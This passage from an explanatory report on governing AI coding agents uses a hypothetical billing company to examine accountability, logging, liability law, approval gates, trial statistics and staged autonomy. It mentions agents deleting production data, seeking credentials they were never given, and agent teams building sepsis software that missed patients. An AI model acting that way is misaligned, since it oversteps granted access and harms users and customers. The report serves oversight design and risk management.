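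| Emails to salons | No | Send a correction |
| A password published by mistake | No | Replace the password and check who used it |
| A deleted column | No | Restore a backup, if one still exists |

Refunds and corrections reduce the harm, but a salon that has received three contradictory emails about its bill may still leave. For these actions, the company needs to limit the damage in advance. Pellworth could hold outgoing emails for an hour, or send 20 and check them before sending the rest.

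Backups also need protection from the agent. Jarmak recommends keeping recovery data where a failure of the main system can't affect it, which PocketOS did not do with its ordinary backups.

Pellworth could also make the deletion of the sign-up column reversible. In June, it could block every program from reading the column but leave the data in place. When the discount program runs in January, it would fail with an error, and an engineer could restore access in minutes. The company would delete the column only after a full year without such an error. This uses a little storage, and someone must remember to delete the column, but it protects the prices even if the developer, the agent and every test miss the discount.

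## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose Pellworth took none of these precautions. In June, an agent deletes the sign-up column, as instructed in the ticket, after a developer approves the command. In January, 300 long-standing salons lose their discount, and nobody can work out what they should have paid.

The blame could fall on the developer who started the agent, Pellworth as her employer, the vendor of the coding tool, or the company that provides the model. Asking which of them is "responsible" combines three questions: who caused the loss, who must explain and repair it, and who pays.

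All four helped cause the loss, as did whoever wrote the ticket, so causation alone doesn't show which of them is responsible. A more useful question is who could most easily have prevented it. Pellworth could have kept a copy of one column for a year at almost no cost, whereas the model provider, to prevent it, would have had to know about a discount program it had never seen.

Pellworth also has to do most of the explaining and repairing, since it has the contracts and knows which programs used the column. Under those contracts, it owes the salons their discount no matter who caused the deletion. Whether it can recover any money from the vendor is a separate question.

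| Candidate | Part in causing the loss | Part in explaining and repairing it | Likely to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approved the command | Explains what she saw and checked | Rarely, since employers usually answer to outsiders for mistakes at work |
| Pellworth | Gave the agent access to production and kept backups for only 30 days | Finds the cause and settles with each salon | Yes |
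| Tool vendor | Let the command through its automated check | Supplies its part of the record | Perhaps, within the limits of its terms |
| Model provider | Its model produced the command | Can add little | Unlikely, especially if Pellworth has no contract with it |

Public arguments about incidents tend to be about the cause, as with Amazon's "user error" account and the PocketOS dispute over what a token could do. Settling the cause doesn't restore lost bookings.

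### What an owner needs

An *accountable owner* is the named person who answers for an agent's actions and has the authority to stop or change them. A company can easily name an owner without giving them that authority. Suppose Pellworth makes its head of product the owner of the coding agent. She can't read its logs, only the platform team can cancel its credentials, and the engineers write its instructions. If the agent starts deleting data on a Saturday, she will hear about it from a customer and have to ask someone else to stop it, so naming her as owner has not made the agent safer.

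To be useful, she would need to see what the agent does, in a form she understands and soon enough to act. She would need to be able to switch it off without asking anyone, which is easier if it has its own identity. She would also need to be able to change its work, for example by removing its access to production, even if that delays a release. Jarmak's principle is to "assign responsibility only where control exists".

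Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, observable or reversible.

An owner also needs time. If Pellworth's Friday check of 20 library updates has to fit into half an hour, each update gets 90 seconds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this problem for companies that develop such models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these developers must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, and must give these people staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to a company like Pellworth, but an owner there would need the same kinds of resources on a smaller scale.

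Even a well-equipped owner has limited control over agents that other organisations run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Pellworth's owner can stop Pellworth's agent. If that agent exchanges invoices with an accounting agent run by a chain of salons, she can cut the connection but can't stop or correct the salons' agent.

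Pellworth could test whether the agent's registered owner has real control by asking her, on an ordinary working day, to stop the agent without help and then explain its last ten actions. If she can't, she is listed as the owner but has little control over the agent.

### Blame without control

A person who approves an agent's actions can be blamed for other people's decisions. Pellworth's developer had perhaps ten seconds to look at one line of code, which matched the ticket. Other people had chosen the agent's access rights, the length of the backups and her workload. But her approval is in the log, so in January she is the obvious person to blame.

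The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. When most people fail at a task, it makes more sense to change the task than to blame the last person who failed. An approver who misses most dangerous commands may even make a company less safe, because managers who believe someone is checking may spend less on backups and access limits.

The reply is that if nobody has to answer for an agent, nobody has much reason to insist on safeguards. A developer who knows she will have to explain the deletion may refuse to approve it until someone has found out which programs read the column. A head of engineering who would have to explain it may pay to keep backups for longer.

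*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people who feel responsible keep more control. The researchers asked 448 Microsoft developers how accountable they felt for different tasks, and had them describe in their own words where they did and did not want AI. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

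| Highest level the developer accepted | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Make suggestions |
| 3 | Do the work, which takes effect only after the developer approves it |
| 4 | Decide and act, unless the developer vetoes it |
| 5 | Decide and act with minimal human involvement |

The median answer was level 3, and 74% of answers were at that level or below. For each standard deviation increase in how accountable developers felt, the odds that they would let AI do the work (level 3) and not just make suggestions (level 2) were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.98). If 70% of developers would otherwise have allowed it, this difference would reduce the share to roughly 66%.

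Accountability had no clear effect on the overall level of autonomy that developers accepted, or on whether they gave up their right to approve the work (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.76 to 1.09). Wu and colleagues say the study found that developers accepted less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome, but that claim is broader than these results support.

Workload had a clearer effect on giving up approval. Developers who found a task demanding were more willing to let AI decide (odds ratio 1.20), while those who saw the task as part of their professional identity were less willing (0.78). This casts doubt on the view that accountable people will insist on safeguards, because overworked developers have the strongest incentive to let the agent decide, and the study gives little reason to think that feeling accountable would stop them.

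The study can't settle the matter, though. It covers one company, measures accountability with a single question per task, and records what developers say they would accept. It also measures how accountable developers feel, whereas an accountable owner has a formal role and, ideally, the power that goes with it.

Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a problem they call "deferred answerability". A developer who has only an optional veto may not look at the work until something has failed. Earlier research suggests that people think more carefully about a decision when they know in advance that they will have to explain it, and that they tend to defend it if they have to explain it only after the outcome is known. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend that developers answer for how they reviewed the work as well as how it turned out.

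At Pellworth, the developer could note before the deletion which programs she had searched for uses of the column. If the discount program was in a repository she had no permission to open, she did her job, and the company should look at who set the permissions. The head of engineering would answer for the decision to let agents delete production data at all. This division seems fair because each of them answers for something they could have done differently.

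### Responsibility in a team of agents

When several agents share a job, the question of who is responsible for the whole job also arises among the agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

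Programs built by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points smaller than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between one and five points for two less capable models. But when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent running the same model.

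The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because each coder worked on its own module, and the harm became visible only when the modules ran together. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. The difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the models.

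The researchers tried several remedies. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work, or requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements. On the sepsis job, a team with both scored 32 points higher than an ordinary team.

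The coders who had been told they were all responsible could also edit any file, so the safety lead mainly added a clear assignment of responsibility. This supports naming one owner over asking everyone to take care, at least among agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and an Anthropic programme supported the work. A Claude model also judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. The score on the sepsis job rewards treating more patients, regardless of the downsides, so a team could improve its score just by being more cautious. The safety document seems to have raised the score this way, because it didn't make agents test the program more often.

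In Pellworth's billing repair, an agent acting as safety lead might run the January discount against the new database and discover the problem in June. But it couldn't explain the loss to a salon or pay for it, so a person would still have to answer for the team's work.

### What the log has to show

In January, Pellworth has to find out which people and rules allowed a column to be deleted. A useful log entry would contain something like this:

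| What to record | Possible entry for the deletion | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, with product and model versions | Billing agent and its version numbers | The vendor may have changed the model since June |
| Person the agent was working for | The developer | Separates her own commands from the agent's |
| Instruction | The ticket as it read that day | Somebody may have edited it later |
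| Access right used, and who granted it | Write access to production, granted in March by the database owner | Leads back to the decision to give access |
| Exact action and target | The full command and the name of the database | A test copy can look just like production |
| Who or what allowed the action | The developer, four seconds after the request appeared | Distinguishes a person's decision from a standing rule or an automated check |
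| What the approver saw | One line of code, with no list of affected programs | Shows whether she had a fair chance of noticing the problem |
| Result | Column deleted, last backup expires in 30 days | Tells the company how long it has to recover the data |

If a rule or an automated check allowed the action, the log should also record which version was in force. Jarmak recommends tying each check's result to the version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment in which it ran. Without that record, Pellworth might test the current check in January, find that it blocks the deletion, and wrongly conclude that someone bypassed the check in June.

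The software should write one log entry before the agent acts and another afterwards. A log written only afterwards might show nothing if the system crashed just after sending the command. Pellworth also has to store the log where the agent can't edit it.

How long to keep the entries depends on how long a mistake can stay hidden. Many routine logs are of little use after a few weeks, so a company might reasonably delete them after 90 days. Under that policy, Pellworth would have lost its record of the June deletion by September, four months before the company needed it. Pellworth should keep records of irreversible actions for at least one full business cycle, which here means a year.

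### Blaming the AI in California

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. All four candidates in the Pellworth case could fall within that wording. The section began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

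It is narrow because it removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. A salon that sued would still have to prove a claim under ordinary law, for example that Pellworth had broken its contract or been careless. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault lies with others. The tool vendor could point out that Pellworth's own ticket had asked for the deletion.

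A vendor can no longer argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The second argument is likely to cause trouble because it is nearly the same as the first in a case like PocketOS, where an agent looked for a credential nobody had given it. The statute doesn't define the difference, so courts will have to.

According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want companies that make or use advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses those models.

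### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU is about to change its rules on harm caused by defective products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

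Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court can have applied the new rules to a product yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the market date by one day.

Many countries will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive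 generally affects claims between private parties only through national law, so people in the late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

Even where the new rules apply, they would not help Pellworth's salons. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally, not for purely financial losses. A hairdresser who works alone is a natural person, but the sign-up prices are business data and an overcharge is a financial loss. The databases at Replit and PocketOS also held business data, so rules of this kind would probably not have covered their loss either.

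The directive would matter if an agent's mistake injured someone. Suppose a salon uses Pellworth's software to record that a customer is allergic to hair dye. An agent's change to the booking page removes the warning, and the customer is hospitalised with a severe reaction. If she can show that the software was defective, she can claim from Pellworth as its manufacturer, even if Pellworth reviewed the change carefully.

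It is less clear whether she could also claim from the vendor of the coding agent. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable, but a component must be integrated into the product or connected with it, and a tool that wrote some of the code doesn't obviously qualify. She might argue that the coding agent was itself a defective product that caused her injury, but no court has decided that question under the new rules.

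Pellworth would be in a different position if it sold agents itself. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault. If Pellworth put its name on a booking agent built on another company's model, it would count as the manufacturer.

The new rules give companies another reason to keep good logs. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a folder of raw transcripts might not be enough.

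To recover financial losses, people in the EU still depend on contracts and national rules about fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have changed some of those rules, but the EU withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over it.

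### Does the EU require a person to oversee a coding agent?

The EU's AI Act probably does not require human oversight of most coding agents. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that these duties still cover eight listed categories of use, but that the EU has postponed the compliance deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The categories include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs invoicing code doesn't belong on that list merely because it can act without approval.

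The software's purpose can change the answer. If Pellworth started selling a program that ranks applicants for salon jobs, that program would probably be high-risk, and Pellworth would have to design it so that people could oversee it, even if an agent had written all the code. The duty would concern how people supervise the ranking. It would not require a person to approve each command the agent ran while writing the program, so for now the company can decide whether to require that approval.

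### Contracts and insurance

Pellworth's loss is financial, so what it can recover depends mainly on its contract with the tool vendor. Such contracts can leave nearly all the risk with the customer. For example, JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA.

Suppose that refunds, staff time and departing salons cost Pellworth $60,000. Pellworth pays $100 a month for each of its ten developers to use the coding tool, and the vendor's terms limit liability to one year's fees. Pellworth could recover at most $12,000, a fifth of its loss, and only if it showed that the vendor had broken the contract. That would be hard when the agent did what the ticket asked.

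The EU directive doesn't allow a company to limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause in the salon's terms could not defeat the allergic customer's claim. That protection doesn't cover Pellworth's own financial losses. If another company was also liable for the customer's injury, Pellworth could compensate her and then seek a contribution from that company under national law, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Reed Smith advises companies to check what their contracts provide about such claims, and whether suppliers must hand over the information needed to defend one. Pellworth would want the vendor's record of why its automated check allowed the deletion.

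Reed Smith also recommends reviewing product liability, cyber and professional liability insurance, especially the exclusions. These policies can leave gaps when an agent makes a mistake. A cyber policy that covers only attacks may not pay when a company's own agent deletes data using valid credentials. A professional liability policy may cover the salons' claims but not the cost of reconstructing the prices. Policies differ, so Pellworth should ask its insurer about this exact case and get the answer in writing before giving an agent write access to production.

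## Handing over one kind of action at a time

Contracts and insurance can shift some of the cost of a mistake, but Pellworth still has to decide which actions its agent may take without a person's approval. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers by theme. Reliability came up in 66% of them. In 59%, developers asked for agents that show what they are doing, work within limits or make only mistakes that someone can undo. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure", and deleting the sign-up column would be such a failure.

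Developers don't seem to match autonomy to risk. In the same survey, they reported how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from testing to security work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2%. At Pellworth, an agent's autonomy might therefore depend more on who started it than on what it was doing. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions and set different rules for different kinds of action.

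Executives attach conditions too. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 98% of 200 senior leaders surveyed, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the US and Canada, would let agents change production autonomously under specific conditions. A leader would say no only if no safeguard were enough, which makes the figure less striking. All the respondents' organisations were already engaged with agents, and Caylent sells agent-based software delivery. According to RCPmag's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight*, only 8.5% preferred an agent to resolve incidents by itself, with people reviewing the result afterwards. Another 30.5% wanted the agent to raise the alarm and a person to decide what to do.

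### When a handover is worth it

A company should hand over an action class when the human time it saves is worth more than the added expected loss plus the cost of the safeguards. The added expected loss is the rise in the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure:

T > (p₁ − p₀) × C + S

Here T is the value of the time saved on one action, p₀ is the chance of failure when a person approves the action, and p₁ is the chance when nobody does. C is the cost of a failure, and S is the cost of safeguards per action. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold, in which the reliability an agent needs depends on the time it saves divided by the expected cost of a failure.

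Pellworth's gates affect different parts of this rule. Narrow access rights and staged releases lower C, because a mistake reaches fewer systems and customers. The quality of the approval determines the gap between p₁ and p₀, since an approver who never catches a mistake prevents no failures. The accountable owner has to choose the numbers and answer for them, and should include the salons' losses.

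The table applies the rule to three actions from the billing ticket. All the numbers are invented, and a developer's hour costs $60.

| | Library update | Fix to the invoicing code | Deleting a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved by dropping approval | $10 | $30 | $60 |
| Chance of failure with approval | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of failure without approval | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Cost of a failure | $400 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
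| Added expected loss | $2 | $90 | $1,200 |
| Safeguards | $3 | $5 | $10 |
| Gain or loss per action | $5 gain | $65 loss | $1,150 loss |

Pellworth would gain $5 per update by handing library updates to the agent, or $100 a week for 20 updates. That gain has to cover the one-off cost of setting up the agent's credentials.

The $400 estimate depends on rollback working, so that a bad update takes a few hours of work to fix. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Without rollback, a bad update might take the booking site down for an afternoon and cost $4,000. The added expected loss would rise from $2 to $20, and Pellworth should keep the approval even though the agent is no worse.

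Rollback helps less with the invoicing code, because it can't recall invoices that salons have already received. Suppose Pellworth calculates every invoice with both the old and the new code, and holds back any that differ. A failure might then cost $500 and the safeguards $10. The total cost of the handover would fall to $25, less than the $30 it saves. But if dropping approval raised the chance of failure by four percentage points instead of three, the cost would reach $30 and the gain would disappear. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar sensitivity in a mathematical model, where a small change in ability can abruptly switch the best choice between no delegation, delegation with checks and full delegation. Pellworth can't estimate the rise to within one percentage point, so it should keep approving these fixes for now.

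The case for requiring approval before the column is deleted is clear. Even if the approver caught only 13.6% of bad deletions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the approval would prevent an expected loss of about $245 and cost $60. Pellworth could let the agent block access to the column and leave the deletion a year later to a person. A mistaken block might cost only $500, so the same rise of two percentage points would add $10 to the expected loss. With $20 of safeguards, the total would be $30, still less than the $60 approval, so Pellworth could reasonably let the agent block the column.

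The choice also doesn't have to be all or nothing within a class. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected cost per action as

T(a) = cᵣ(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here T(a) is a cost, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, cᵣ is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how far unreviewed errors spread into later actions. If errors don't spread, T(a) is lowest when people review either every action or none, but if they do, reviewing only some can be best. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. If the expected harm rises to 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. The paper presents the model as conceptual and does not fit it to data, but the model gives a reason to keep checking some library updates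 after the handover.

### What a clean trial can show

To use the rule, Pellworth has to estimate how often the agent would fail without approval. Suppose Pellworth runs a trial of n updates and none fails. If the true failure rate is p and the updates are independent, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

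Small trials show very little about how often an agent fails. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that after ten runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. An agent with that rate would get through ten runs without a failure about 5% of the time. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the eleventh run will fail.

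Pellworth could also use the decision rule to work out how long a trial it would need. Subtracting the cost of the safeguards from the time saved, and dividing by the cost of a failure, gives the largest acceptable rise in the chance of failure. A trial without failures is long enough if it puts the agent's whole failure rate below that figure.

| | Largest acceptable rise | Clean runs needed | Actions at Pellworth | Length of trial |
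|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library update | 1.75% | About 170 | 20 a week | Two months |
| Fix to the invoicing code | 0.83% | About 360 | 2 a week | Three and a half years |
| Deleting a column | 0.083% | About 3,600 | 6 a year | 600 years |

Taneja and Weber propose similar numbers: 29 clean runs for documentation and tests, and 149 for library changes and merges. They sell a product that controls agents' actions, and they chose the acceptable failure rates, but a company can repeat the calculation with its own rates.

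Demanding a perfect record can also rule out good agents. The agent in the example fails on 1% of library updates, which is acceptable, but it would have only an 18% chance of completing 170 updates without a failure. Allowing one failure would raise its chance of passing to about 25% but lengthen the trial to about 270 updates. An agent that failed on 0.2% of updates would pass the original trial about 71% of the time. Trials therefore work best for agents that are much more reliable than they need to be.

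Pellworth doesn't need 95% confidence for library updates. If the failure rate without approval turned out to be 3%, the company would lose about $3 per update, or $60 a week, until someone noticed. It can afford to take that risk and watch the results, but not with deletions, where one mistake costs $60,000 and might go unnoticed for months.

The 3/n bound also depends on the trial resembling the work that follows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes may only mean that the cases were easy, or that the tests never reached the conditions in which the software fails. A trial from March to May, for example, would not include the January discount. Thirty updates to the same library also provide less evidence than 30 independent runs.

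Pellworth should also count every update that a developer rejected or corrected as a failure. Otherwise, as Taneja and Weber warn, a clean record may reflect the reviewer's work rather than the agent's. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting it. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat its mistakes if it worked alone. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing agents' actions, so many teams would have no record to count.

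Even after a successful trial, Pellworth should expect about ten bad updates a year, assuming 20 updates a week and a failure rate of 1%. The owner should know this before the handover, so that the first one isn't a surprise.

### When the agent changes

A trial tests a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and access rights, so its results may not hold when any of these changes. A new model may be better on average and still fail on updates that the old one handled well. Qu and colleagues found that the same model overstepped its task far more often in some products than in others. Jarmak and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both recommend measuring again after a change of model. Some agents also revise their own instructions, skills and memory as they work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should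 therefore depend on current evidence.

Repeating the full trial every time would be impractical, because Pellworth needs two months to collect 170 updates and vendors sometimes release new models almost that often. Pellworth could instead run the new version on those 170 past updates in a test copy, then require approval for a few weeks. This is weaker evidence, because past updates don't test how the agent will handle libraries that change next month, but it may be enough for a reversible action. Pellworth should also keep the old version available until the new one has passed, if the vendor allows it.

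### Five stages

A company can widen an agent's authority in stages, separately for each action class. Library updates could go through these five:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Predicts which updates developers will reject, without affecting any | Its predictions match most of their decisions |
| Propose | Prepares updates, which a developer merges | Developers merge nearly all of them unchanged |
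| Act with approval | Merges each update after a developer agrees | The trial meets the limit set in advance, and a practice rollback works |
| Act with later review | Merges updates that pass the tests, and a developer checks them on Friday | Failures stay below the limit for several months, and monitoring catches them before the Friday check does |
| Act alone | Merges updates that pass the tests, with only automatic monitoring | Not applicable |

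The agent's credentials should enforce the stages, so that an agent at the "propose" stage cannot merge changes. Delegated control begins at the fourth stage, where the credentials would let the agent merge only changes to the list of libraries. The pipeline would release each update to 20 salons first and roll it back if errors increased.

Pellworth may have little reason to go further. The Friday check takes half an hour, so dropping it would save about $30 a week. The check is also how the company would learn of failures its monitoring missed.

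Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes similar stages for agents that repair faults in Microsoft Azure's networks. An agent moves to the next stage only after it has met targets for successful repairs, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often engineers overrule it, all for a minimum period. For well-understood faults, the system resolved more than 90% of incidents without a person. It took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. Malik, who works for Microsoft, gives neither the targets nor the number of incidents, so other companies can copy the method but can't judge how strict it was.

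*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the web-hosting company Vercel handed some of its code review to an agent, in a large shared codebase with more than 400 pull requests a week. At first the agent rated the risk of each change without acting on the rating, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the agent's instructions. The agent then posted its ratings and reasons where engineers could dispute them. It started approving low-risk changes only after that, and high-risk ones still needed a person. The agent now handles 58% of pull requests without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

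In its first two steps, Vercel tested whether the agent could recognise low-risk changes. People were still reviewing those changes, so Vercel could not tell whether the changes would fail more often without review. A company can only learn that after the handover, which is a good reason to start with changes it can reverse.

Meta uses past results more directly. For some automated changes, it keeps a separate record for each runbook, a written procedure for one kind of change. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), a runbook qualifies for automatic merging only if its changes over the past 60 days were rarely reversed or rejected by people and were numerous enough to support a conclusion. Meta excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names to avoid automating changes to tests without human oversight.

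These companies have handed over only part of their work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, but that just over 19% go through without a human reviewer. Six national cybersecurity agencies from five countries also favour a gradual approach. Their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends using agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and deploying them incrementally, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

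### Taking control back

Reducing an agent's autonomy should be easier than increasing it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework in which agents gain autonomy skill by skill. A person must authorise each promotion, but the system withdraws autonomy automatically when quality drops. This makes sense because an unnecessary withdrawal would add about three hours of approvals a week for Pellworth's developers, whereas a late one could harm salons.

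The limit has to allow for bad luck. Suppose an agent loses the right to merge after three failed updates within four weeks. An agent that fails 1% of the time would reach that limit in about 5% of four-week periods. If its failure rate rose to 5%, it would reach the limit in about 77% of them. A limit of two failures would catch problems sooner, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would then reach it in about 20% of periods.

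Some events should move the agent back immediately, whatever its average:

- it acts outside its class, for example by editing the invoicing code during a library update;
- a rollback fails;
- the log has gaps;
- the model or an important setting changes;
- the accountable owner leaves and nobody takes over.

When the agent at Azure fails more often on one kind of incident, its authority drops for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Pellworth would also need developers who have time to start approving actions again.

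Adding an approval step doesn't fix whatever went wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both autonomy levels it compared. The levels differed in the form each failure took, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. If Pellworth's agent used a credential it should not have had, the company should remove the credential as well as restore the approval prompt.

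*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious approach than restarting the count at zero after a repair. It keeps the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assumes that the repair has not improved reliability. Pellworth would then need more clean updates before trusting the agent again. This prevents a company from disregarding a failure just because it has fixed the fault.

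### Rare failures that averages miss

One objection to the decision rule is that a trial can miss a rare disaster that outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose one library update in 100,000 contains malicious code that a developer would have caught, and letting it through would cost Pellworth $500,000. That risk adds $5 to the expected loss of every update, which cancels the whole gain from the handover. Ruling out such a failure rate would take 300,000 updates without a failure, or nearly 300 years of updates at Pellworth.

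But the rule counts only failures that approval would have prevented. A developer who spends ten minutes on an update may well miss malicious code, so keeping the approval may offer little protection. Pellworth would do better to wait a week before adopting each new release, because someone else may find the problem first. It could also keep approval for libraries that handle payments or passwords.

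When a single failure could be ruinous and irreversible, a company should leave the decision to people rather than rely on the agent's average performance. Jarmak calls this a permanent approval floor, which applies however long the agent's record stays clean. Taneja and Weber's system never lets agents take 13 of its 33 kinds of action alone, including deployments, destructive commands and changes to access rights. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also requires people to make decisions about the rules themselves, such as whether to change the requirements, widen an agent's authority or switch off a safeguard.

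People can make these decisions badly too, as Pellworth's developer did when she approved the deletion within seconds. Leaving them to people helps only if those people have the time and access to investigate. Pellworth deletes six columns a year. Spending an hour on each to find out which programs use it would cost $360 a year, compared with $60,000 for one mistake.
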